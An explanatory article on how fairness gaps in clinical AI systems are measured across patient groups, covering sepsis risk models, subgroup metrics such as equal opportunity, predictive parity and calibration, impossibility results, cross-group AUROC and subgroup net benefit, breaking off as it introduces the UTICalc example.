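# Fairness testing of clinical AI: how gaps between patient groups are measured and reduced

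## Clinical AI systems and the patients they are tested on

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates a patient's risk of illness, reads medical images, or answers medical questions and drafts notes. Developers build most of it with machine learning, fitting a model to the records of past patients so that it can apply the patterns in them to new patients. A system can perform well on average but worse for some patients, such as older people, speakers of a minority language, or members of an ethnic group that hardly appears in the records. Fairness testing measures these gaps. The tester divides patients into subgroups by a shared characteristic, called the sensitive attribute, and compares how well the system performs in each.

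Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

### Risk models, image classifiers and language models

A risk model uses facts from a patient's health record, such as age and laboratory results, to calculate a number for how likely some event is. One widely used example, the Epic Sepsis Model, predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health record software, sells the model. Its second version gives every patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey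 and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025.

*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) counts even a rule as simple as a fixed starting age for mammograms as a clinical algorithm. This makes sense because a single starting age can serve patient groups unequally. The paper cites US research that screening would have to begin ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to detect breast cancer at a similar rate.

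An image classifier scores how likely a picture is to show a disease. In South Africa, mobile clinics use one to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and one programme had screened more than 450,000 people from 33 such clinics by late 2024, according to Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026). Other classifiers examine photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI products as medical devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

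Hospitals use language models to turn consulting-room conversations into draft notes (as "ambient scribes"), draft messages and suggest billing codes. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had a language model connected to their records in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to connect one within a year. However, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. US law excludes some software, such as administrative support tools, from the definition of a medical device. Language models are also harder to test because they produce free text. A draft note has no score to check against a diagnosis, so the tester must first decide what counts as an error.

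### From a score to a decision

A risk score affects care only when someone uses it to make a decision. Usually, the system flags every patient whose score is at or above a chosen value, called the decision threshold, and clinicians take some action for those patients that they would not otherwise take.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a 10% threshold, with advanced surgery for women at or above it and conservative surgery for women below. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. A threshold of *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per true case, which is 19 at 5% and 1.5 at 40%. Clinicians from different countries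 proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. The choice is a judgement about how bad one error is compared with the other, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that it be made on medical grounds, not to maximise a statistic. They add that the right weights for the two errors can vary with the patient.

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four cells. The table shows the counts for 10,000 hospital visits, using the rates that Wong and colleagues measured for the sepsis model at the University of Michigan. They set the threshold at each hospital system so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

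| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| Not flagged | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| All | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease (here, sepsis), which is 410 of 10,000, or 4.1%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, 246 of 410, or 60%. It misses the other 164, so the false negative rate is 40%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not flag, 7,960 of 9,590, or 83%, so the false positive rate is 17%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 246 of 1,876, or 13%, so about seven in eight alarms are false.

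Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If 20% of patients have sepsis, the same software, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, flags 1,200 patients with sepsis and 1,360 without it, so 47% of its alarms are correct.

Researchers often summarise a model with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC needs no threshold, but it gives little idea of how often the model's alarms will be right on the ward. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the same Epic model and reported an AUROC of 0.86, but only 14.5% of patients flagged at a threshold of 25 had sepsis.

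A given score also means different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to flag 60% of sepsis cases. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, and the patients differed. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

### How an average can conceal a group

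Suppose a hospital tests a system on 9,000 patients from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one, and one patient in ten in each group has the disease. The larger group then contains 900 ill patients and the smaller group 100. If the system's sensitivity is 90% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, it flags 810 of the 900 and 60 of the 100. Overall, it flags 870 of the 1,000 ill patients, a sensitivity of 87%.

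An ill patient in the smaller group is four times as likely to go unflagged as one in the larger group. The smaller group makes up a tenth of the patients but accounts for 40 of the 130 missed cases. This difference is not visible in the overall figure of 87%, which is only slightly below 90%.

Overall sensitivity is an average weighted by each group's share of the *ill* patients, so it changes with the mix of patients. If the disease were twice as common in the smaller group, the system would flag 930 of 1,100 ill patients and overall sensitivity would drop to 84.5%, although no patient's chance of detection had changed. If the test data had included only 100 people from the smaller group and 9,900 from the larger one, overall sensitivity would have been 89.7%. Testing fewer people from the smaller group therefore makes the system look better. A group is underrepresented when its share of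 the training or test data is smaller than its share of the patients on whom the system will be used. In draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA warns manufacturers that underrepresentation in test data can make performance problems harder to find.

In the study by Wong and colleagues, Black patients made up 57% of the sepsis cases at Emory (1,074 of 1,880) but 2.3% at Oregon Health & Science University (53 of 2,326). If the model had missed all 53, Oregon's overall sensitivity would have dropped by less than 1.5 percentage points.

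### Differences in health, in performance and in care

In reports on clinical AI, "disparity" can mean a difference between groups in their health, in how well the system works for them, or in the care they receive because of it. People often confuse these differences, which call for different responses.

Patient groups can differ in health regardless of any AI system. In the Wong study, 2.3% of White patients' visits at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, met the criteria for sepsis, compared with 1.3% of Black patients' visits, so a system that flags White patients there more often may be right. But the records are incomplete. The study's definition of sepsis counts only patients who had body fluids cultured and received antibiotics, so it misses patients whose infection nobody recognised. Wits University raises the same concern about southern Africa, where apparent health need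 may reflect who can reach a clinic. Some recorded differences in health may therefore reflect earlier differences in care.

A system performs differently across patient groups when its errors differ between them. Chakradeo and colleagues cite a diabetes risk score, developed from the Framingham study in Massachusetts, that overestimated risk for White Americans and underestimated it for Black Americans. Statisticians have several formal criteria for equal performance, and a system can meet one while failing another. One criterion, equal opportunity, requires the same sensitivity in every group.

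Differences in care are what patients experience, such as a later antibiotic, a missed referral or a longer wait. Poor performance for a group often leads to them, as when a US algorithm that treated past spending as a sign of illness selected too few Black patients for extra help. Care can also differ when a system predicts well for every group.

Appointment scheduling shows how accurate predictions can still lead to unequal treatment. Many clinics predict which patients will miss their appointments and book a second patient into the same slot or an adjacent one. Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of missing an appointment, another has a 10% chance, and the clinic predicts both correctly. The clinic double-books the first patient, who still arrives seven times out of ten and then has to share the slot. If members of one racial group miss appointments more often, for whatever reason, they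 will also be double-booked more often, including those who always come on time. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients had the higher no-show rate, and showed that standard scheduling methods made them wait about 30% longer than other patients.

The disparity in waiting times comes from how the clinic uses the predictions. Differences in disease play no part, and the disparity can arise even when the predictions are accurate. Samorani and colleagues therefore changed the scheduling goal. Their scheduler minimised the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest, which removed the disparity at a similar cost to the clinic. Schedulers that ignored race did not both remove the disparity and keep the cost similar.

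When the four health systems in the Wong study switched to the second sepsis model, the first kept calculating scores in the background but triggered no alerts. Even large errors for one patient group would therefore not have changed anyone's treatment.

Clean examples of groups that differ in health but for whom a model performs equally well are harder to find. Wong and colleagues audited the second model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance closely followed the sepsis rate, with no major departure that suggested an effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because performance that follows the sepsis rate may still differ between groups whose rates differ. The audit also compared AUROC and typical scores, neither of which measures the share of ill patients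 missed in each group.

### Who does the testing, and on which patients

Developers first test a model on their own data. In internal validation, they hold back some patients' data from training and check the model on it. This is easy and necessary, but the held-back patients come from the same population as the training patients, so a group missing from one set will usually be missing from the other.

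External validation uses patients from a different place, period or setting. The developer can do it, and the FDA's non-binding draft guidance recommends that test data generally come from sites not used in development. For products that need authorisation, the manufacturer runs the tests and FDA reviewers examine the results. Independent researchers can also do it, sometimes very late. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the first Epic Sepsis Model was in hundreds of hospitals before any independent evaluation. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUROC of 0.63 and flagged a third of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed the poor performance, understandably, since they see alerts one patient at a time.

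Other researchers' results can match a developer's figures. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites for the second version of its sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at their four health systems. But the model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. When they are included, the share of Michigan's sepsis patients that the model flagged in time falls from 60% to about 42%. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can run a blood test, so the share of sepsis patients the model misses for this reason depends on where they are treated.

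Unlike in earlier tests, a system in live use starts to affect the outcomes used to judge it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of what defines a sepsis case. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can stay accurate after deployment and still harm patients through a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a model predicts a poor result from treatment for some group, doctors may withhold the treatment, the patients then do badly, and the prediction looks correct. Measuring accuracy will not expose this, but a trial can, by giving some patients care with the system and others care without it and comparing how they fare. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

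After a model is installed, most of the fairness testing falls to the hospital. UC Davis Health in California, for example, built its own model to find patients likely to need hospital or emergency care in the following year. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* compared the model's predictions with actual unplanned admissions and emergency visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. It is less clear how common such checks are. Chang and colleagues report that, among US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 74% said they had evaluated at least some models for bias, 57% said they had evaluated all or most, and 21% did not know. Two-thirds assigned evaluation to a dedicated committee or task force, usually alongside others. About half of the hospitals answered the survey, and they were asked how many models they had evaluated, not how. A hospital that compared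 average scores for men and women could therefore give the same answer as one that compared missed cases by race, language and neighbourhood.

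## Comparing error rates, ranking and calibration between groups

A hospital that wants to compare groups must first choose what to compare. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues counted 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies for their review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2026). Their 2025 preprint had 62 metrics from 41 studies. Six criteria cover the main ideas.

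Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients in group A, of whom 200 are ill, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 100 are ill. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Ill, missed | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 720 | 810 |

### Six criteria

Equal opportunity holds when sensitivity, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the same in both groups:

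TPR(A) = TPR(B)

The system passes here because 160/200 and 80/100 are both 80%. This criterion matters most where missing a case of disease does far more harm than a false alarm, as in screening for tuberculosis.

Equalized odds adds a second equality, for the false positive rate (FPR):

TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B)

The system passes again, since its false positive rate is 10% in both groups (80/800 and 90/900). If the rates differed, healthy people in one group could undergo more needless scans, biopsies or treatment. Matos and colleagues describe a study in which intensive care models had higher false positive rates for patients who were older, Black, female or from poorer communities. The study used a threshold of 0.5 for demonstration, so a hospital with another threshold might find different gaps.

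Predictive parity holds when positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in both groups:

PPV(A) = PPV(B)

The system does not meet predictive parity, which requires alarms to be correct equally often in each group. In group A, 160 of 240 alarms are correct (67%), compared with 80 of 170 (47%) in group B. Because most alarms for group B are false, doctors may start to discount them, including the correct ones.

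PPV falls as prevalence falls, so a low PPV in one group does not by itself show that a model is worse there. It helps to check a second measure. *seeBias* (2025) examines a model that predicts whether patients whose hearts stop outside hospital will regain circulation. Among 11,730 test patients, PPV was notably lower for Black patients than for White patients, which could have been due solely to a lower rate of regained circulation. But AUROC was also lower for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients, so the model was worse in these groups at distinguishing patients who regained circulation from those who did not.

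Demographic parity holds when the system flags the same share of each group:

flagged(A) ÷ all(A) = flagged(B) ÷ all(B)

The system flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B, so it fails a test that requires equal shares. This makes little sense as a general test of a diagnostic system, because a perfect system would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B and would also fail. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that clinicians do not expect a model to predict illness equally often in men and women.

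Comparing flag rates between groups is more useful when a flag brings a benefit and the recorded outcomes are suspect, because the other criteria here all depend on those outcomes being correct. Matos and colleagues suggest that this comparison might have exposed the problem with the US algorithm that used past spending as a sign of illness earlier.

A modified version, conditional statistical parity, compares flag rates among patients who are alike in some medically relevant way. Suppose that in both groups the system flags 30% of patients over 65 and 10% of younger patients, and that 700 patients in group A and 350 in group B are over 65. The system then flags 240 patients in group A and 170 in group B, as in the example, and age explains the whole difference. If a difference remains after accounting for known risk factors, Matos and colleagues say, it may point to an overlooked risk factor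 or to a flaw in how patients came to be included in the data.

Leaving sensitive attributes such as sex out of a model does not equalise flag rates between groups. The review cites a model for predicting glaucoma surgery, built on data from nearly 40,000 patients. The gap in flag rates between the sexes was 0.134 when the model left out sensitive attributes and 0.038 when it included them.

The last two criteria apply to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Calibration within groups holds when a score means the same risk in each group:

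P(ill, given score *s*) = *s*, in group A and in group B, for every *s*

Calibration matters when doctors tell patients their risk or use a risk threshold to decide on treatment. Clinical guidelines for heart disease, for example, use thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. If a model overestimates risk in one group, some people in that group will take drugs they do not need, and if it underestimates risk, some will go without drugs they need.

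Suppose the system in the example reports a risk of 67% for every flagged patient and 5% for everyone else. Those are the true rates in group A, but in group B they imply about 157 ill patients when there are only 100.

*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, measures such errors with the expected calibration error. The tester sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, finds the gap between average predicted and observed risk in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of patients. The result is zero in group A and about 6 percentage points in group B. The average can be small even when one range of scores is badly wrong, so *KAISEN* also reports the bin with the largest gap.

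AUROC parity holds when the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones equally well inside each group:

AUROC(A) = AUROC(B)

A model may have learned the signs of disease in one group but not in another. Testers compare its performance between the groups and report the result as a difference or a ratio. Matos and colleagues cite a study of Epic's deterioration index, which predicts which hospital patients will get worse. The index's AUROC was at least as high for most groups as for the reference group, but for patients of unknown ethnicity it was 0.93 times the reference group's.

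Patient groups with equal AUROC can still differ in sensitivity, or all have poor sensitivity, because sensitivity also depends on the decision threshold. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care, found that models could have poor sensitivity despite a high AUROC or a low false positive rate.

### Why a system cannot meet all of them

The system in the example meets equalized odds and fails predictive parity. This is a matter of arithmetic. In a group of *N* patients with prevalence *p*, the system flags *N* × *p* × TPR ill patients and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR healthy ones. PPV is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so the ratio of false to true alarms is

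(1 − PPV)/PPV = ((1 − *p*) × FPR) / (*p* × TPR)

Solving for FPR gives

FPR = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × TPR

In group A the FPR is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. For group B to have the same PPV of 67% at the same sensitivity, its FPR must be 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4.4%. Specificity in group B therefore has to rise from 90% to 95.6%, cutting false alarms among its 900 healthy patients from 90 to 40. The system then meets equal opportunity and predictive parity but no longer meets equalized odds.

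Even if the system flagged all 100 ill patients in group B, its PPV there would be only 53% because of the 90 false alarms. A stricter threshold for group B would cut false alarms but would usually miss more ill patients. The model can match both figures across the groups only if it separates ill from healthy patients better in group B than in group A.

The identity implies a result that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of disease, *p*/(1 − *p*), which here is 2.25 to 1. The false positive rates can therefore be equal only if prevalence is the same in both groups or there are no false positives. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a thesis on hiring software, describes equal predictive value and equal error rates as mathematically impossible to combine when base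 rates differ, but this leaves out the case with no false positives.

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved a related result for scores in 2016. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prevalence is equal in both groups or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy patients do too. In the example, calibrating the scores in group B means reporting 47% for flagged patients and 2% for the rest. Ill patients then have an average score of 38% in group B and 54% in group A, although the system detects ill patients equally well in both groups.

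If a doctor acts on any calibrated risk of 50% or more, every flagged patient in group A gets treatment and nobody in group B does. The effect is this extreme because the example system gives only two scores, and it would be milder in a model with many scores.

These theorems concern exact equality and do not show how large a conflict will be. If 18% of group B were ill rather than 10%, its PPV would be 64%, a difference from 67% that few clinicians would notice. The theorems also do not show that a gap found in a real hospital was unavoidable. A system that misses 20% of ill patients in one group and 40% in the other may just be a poor system. Both proofs take the prevalence figures as given, but recorded prevalence will be too low in a group that doctors underdiagnose.

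The proofs also do not show which criterion to give up. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, say the choice depends on the intended clinical use and the kind of disparity, and they concentrate on calibration. *KAISEN* reports its measures side by side without claiming to satisfy all of them. That seems sensible for a tester, but a hospital still has to choose among them because it has to set a threshold.

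### Ranking inside a group and across groups

A model can have the same AUROC in two groups and still rank ill patients in one group below healthy patients in the other. Suppose it gives every ill patient in group A a score of 80 and every healthy one 60, while ill patients in group B score 40 and healthy ones 20. AUROC is a perfect 1 in both groups, because within each group every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one. But with a threshold of 50, the system flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

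The within-group AUROC does not capture this because it compares patients only with others in their own group, whereas a hospital normally applies one threshold, or one waiting list, to everybody.

The problem does lower the overall AUROC. The 300 ill and 1,700 healthy patients form 510,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The model ranks 80,000 of these pairs wrongly (100 ill patients in group B times 800 healthy patients in group A), so its overall AUROC is 0.84. The overall AUROC is therefore not an average of the AUROCs within each group, which are both 1.

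A measure is non-collapsible when the overall figure is not an average of the subgroup figures. Sensitivity is collapsible because the overall figure is a weighted average of the group figures, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. AUROC is non-collapsible because the overall figure also includes pairs of patients from different groups, so it can be higher or lower than every group's figure. For example, if a model ranked patients no better than chance within each group but scored everyone in group A above everyone in group B, both group AUROCs would be 0.5, but the overall AUROC could be 0.60 if disease were more common in group A.

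Which of two models has the higher AUROC can therefore depend on whether it is measured overall or within each group. A second model that ranked 90% of all pairs correctly, both within and across groups, would have a higher overall AUROC than the first (0.90 against 0.84) but a lower one in each group. For a hospital that uses a single threshold, the second model is preferable.

One remedy is the cross-group AUROC, which compares ill patients from one group with healthy patients from another. With *k* groups this gives *k*² figures, including the within-group ones. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose one figure per group instead. Their group-level AUROC takes all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which at least one belongs to the group, and gives the share that are ranked correctly.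 They also define a matching version of the concordance index, which measures how often the patient who has the event earlier had the higher predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues applied both to PREVENT, a set of American Heart Association equations that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They tested its predictions of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which is caused by fatty deposits in the arteries. Their data came from the health records of 554,675 people in the United States, 1.8% of whom developed atherosclerotic disease during follow-up. They calculated the figures below on a test set of 166,088 people.

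| Patients | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

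Racial and ethnic differences are tiny when measured within groups and larger at the group level, which supports the argument that within-group testing misses something. But the two group-level measures conflict. Asian and Hispanic patients have the lowest group-level AUROC among the racial and ethnic groups but the highest group-level concordance, and the pattern is reversed for publicly insured patients. Wang and colleagues do not explain this, and these results make it hard to tell which patients PREVENT serves worse.

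Part of the difficulty lies in how the group-level AUROC is defined. In the example with scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, it is 0.81 for group A and 0.77 for group B. Both are well below 1 because each wrongly ranked pair counts against both groups, although only group B's ill patients go unflagged. The cross-group AUROC does show which group is worse off. It is 1 for ill patients in group A against healthy ones in group B, and 0 for ill patients in group B against healthy ones in group A. Wang and colleagues warn that their measure does not capture calibration, should not be used alone and is very uncertain for small groups.

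Checking calibration within each group also reveals the fault. If every patient who scores 40 in group B is ill and every patient who scores 60 in group A is healthy, the scores cannot be calibrated in both groups.

### Which metrics the Matos review recommends

Of the 63 metrics in the review, 48 compare performance against a recorded outcome, 33 depend on a threshold, and only 19 were developed specifically for health care. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. It subtracts false positives, weighted by their relative harm, from true positives in each group.

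| Advice | Metric | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | AUROC parity | If the tester pairs it with a calibration measure |
| Recommended | Conditional statistical parity | If the medical factor does not interact with the sensitive attribute |
| Recommended | Subgroup net benefit | If there is a clear clinical rationale; needs more testing |
| Use with caution | Sensitivity and false positive rate gaps | Only together |
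| Use with caution | Predictive parity | Only with the gap in negative predictive value |
| Use with caution | Calibration error gaps | Only with a calibration plot for each group and a ranking measure |
| Use with caution | Demographic parity | Only if the groups do not differ in risk |
| Inadvisable | Equalized odds as one metric | Unclear how to combine its two parts |
| Inadvisable | Gaps in overall accuracy or F1 score | Flawed models can score better than sound ones |
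| Inadvisable | Cross-group AUROC | Too little validation |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease. The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV into a single number.

The reviewers caution against relying on sensitivity alone because a system can reach 100% by flagging every patient, which also closes any sensitivity gap between groups. They also criticize calibration error because it depends on how the tester bins the predictions and treats overestimated and underestimated risk alike, though overestimates lead to overtreatment and underestimates to neglect.

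They advise against equalized odds, although it is among the best-known criteria. They object that it merges two rates with different meanings, that researchers disagree on how to merge them, that the word "odds" is misleading, and that it conflicts with predictive parity whenever prevalence differs. *KAISEN*, for instance, merges the rates by taking the larger of the two gaps, so a system whose sensitivity is 10 points lower in group B gets the same result as one whose false positive rate is 10 points higher there. If group B has 100 patients with the disease and 900 without it, the first system misses 10 more patients with the disease while the second raises 90 more false alarms, and a doctor would want to know which had happened.

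This is a good objection to the single number but a much weaker one to the underlying idea, since the reviewers accept the two gaps when a tester reports them side by side. The conflict with predictive parity counts equally against predictive parity, which the reviewers only mark for caution.

The ratings are the reviewers' judgement, and they did not run simulations or test the metrics on patient data. Their standards come largely from guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, who assessed 32 performance measures and considered four things essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Van Calster and Collins worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent support.

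Many developers do not measure fairness at all. In November 2023, *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 high-impact papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none had evaluated a fairness metric.

### Equal performance or a minimum for everyone

Nearly all of these criteria test whether two groups get the same result. Matos and colleagues would rather test whether each group gets a good enough result, arguing that performance will vary between groups anyway. The size of a gap is also of little use to a doctor who doesn't know the level of performance. A drop in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 can matter far less than one from 0.70 to 0.60.

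A system with a sensitivity of 60% in both groups meets equal opportunity. One with 95% in group A and 85% in group B fails it, but is better for both groups if it raises no more false alarms in either.

A system can also achieve equality between groups without helping anyone. In the original example, it could reach predictive parity by raising 100 more false alarms in group A. This would lower group A's PPV to 47% and its specificity to 77.5%, without benefiting group B. This is called levelling down, and THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* says that fairness methods often do it in practice, worsening results for the groups a model already served well.

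The best argument for equality is that a minimum can allow a large and avoidable gap. If the minimum sensitivity is 75%, a system with 95% in group A and 76% in group B passes, although ill patients in group B are nearly five times as likely to go unflagged. Good results in group A are some evidence that more data or a better test could improve results in group B. The people who choose the minimum also may not belong to the group that ends up near it. Matos and colleagues want patients, clinicians, caregivers and policymakers to take part in defining fairness.

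Gaps between groups can also grow as a model ages. Matos and colleagues acknowledge that a group that benefits less at first may be the first to lose out later. They cite a ten-year study of surgical risk models at US veterans' hospitals, in which a pneumonia model's accuracy declined more for Black patients than for White patients.

If improving results for the worse-served group can close the gap, a hospital that stops at the minimum is giving those patients worse care than it could. If not, insisting on equality only makes the other group's care worse. A hospital usually doesn't know whether it can close the gap this way until it has tried, so it seems reasonable to me to use the minimum to decide whether to switch a system on, and the gap to decide what to work on next. This leaves open how long a hospital may go on using a system while a large gap remains.

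Either approach also depends on which groups the tester compares. Suppose sensitivity is 70% for Black women, 90% for Black men, 90% for White women and 70% for White men, with equal numbers of ill patients in each group. Sensitivity is then 80% for women, men, Black patients and White patients. A system could therefore meet both equal opportunity and a 75% minimum when tested by sex and by race separately, while falling below that minimum for Black women and White men. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* reports that Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

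This also happened with real data in the intensive care study, where separate summaries by ethnicity, gender and insurance hid materially different results for combinations of the three, even among the combinations with more patients. However, each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations, and many soon contain too few ill patients to estimate sensitivity reliably.

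## Judging fairness by decisions and outcomes

Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration describe a system's predictions. They leave out how much good the system does once doctors act on those predictions. Net benefit, which weighs true positives (TP) against false positives (FP), puts a number on this. For *N* patients it is

net benefit = (TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)) ÷ *N*

At a decision threshold *t* of 10%, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

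The table applies this to groups A and B from the previous section. The system had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. The table also shows the results if the hospital had no system and treated every patient as high risk.

| Per 1,000 patients, threshold 10% | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| True and false positives | 160 and 80 | 80 and 90 |
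| Net benefit of the system | 0.151 | 0.070 |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 0.111 | 0 |
| Gain over flagging everyone | 0.040 | 0.070 |

A net benefit of 0.151 is equivalent to finding 151 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. By this measure, the system seems to do twice as much for group A as for group B, although its error rates are the same in both. The difference arises because group A has more illness to find. Net benefit cannot exceed prevalence, so its maximum is 0.200 in group A and 0.100 in group B.

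The system adds more net benefit in group B when compared with flagging everyone, but more in group A when compared with flagging nobody, which always has a net benefit of 0. A raw difference in net benefit between groups is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is fair. The tester also has to know what would happen to each group without the model.

*A comparative effectiveness analysis of the PBCG vs. PCPT risks calculators* tested two calculators that help decide which men need a prostate biopsy. At thresholds below 25%, neither had a higher net benefit across all men than a biopsy for everyone. The PBCG calculator did better than the PCPT at every threshold for White men, but worse at every threshold for men who were neither White nor Black.

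### Putting prevalence back

The usual formula for net benefit leaves out a term for prevalence. This matters when a hospital compares two patient groups, but not when it compares two models on the same patients, because the term is then the same for both models. For example, if nobody gets treatment, net benefit is 0 in every group, even though the group with more disease suffers more.

The researchers in the THIS Institute paper, led by Jose Benitez-Aurioles, restore the term. Their subgroup net benefit is

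(1 − prevalence) + λ × net benefit

where λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents in a true positive. A score of 1 means that the group carries no burden from the disease, and 0 means that everyone has it and nobody gets treatment. If treatment prevents half the harm, group A moves from 0.800 without the system to 0.876 with it, and group B from 0.900 to 0.935. Group A is still worse off, but the gap has narrowed from 0.100 to 0.059. What remains of the gap comes largely from the difference in illness, so the change is the figure to judge the model by.

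The researchers tried this on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a research cohort. Their models estimated each person's five-year risk of type 2 diabetes, so that doctors could refer those at 15% risk or more to a diet and exercise programme. The value of λ, 0.58, came from a trial of one such programme. The table shows subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a model that included ethnicity.

| Group | Nobody referred | Model with ethnicity | Gain |
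|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped every group, and Asian people most, which cut the gap between the White and Asian groups by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group, and that group's gain was 32 smaller, a drop of more than half. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by harming both groups with false positives.

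In a second example, on lung cancer screening, the researchers capped the number of scans at 3% of the population and varied how many went to the most deprived fifth. Across the best available policies, that fifth's score varied by 4.2 per 10,000 and the whole population's by 0.8, so favouring the most deprived patients lowered the overall score only slightly.

### UTICalc with and without race

About 7% of feverish children under two in emergency departments have a urinary tract infection. Children this young cannot give a urine sample on request, so a doctor who wants one without delay has to pass a catheter into the bladder, which is uncomfortable. The UTICalc calculator estimates the risk of infection to help the doctor decide whether to do this.

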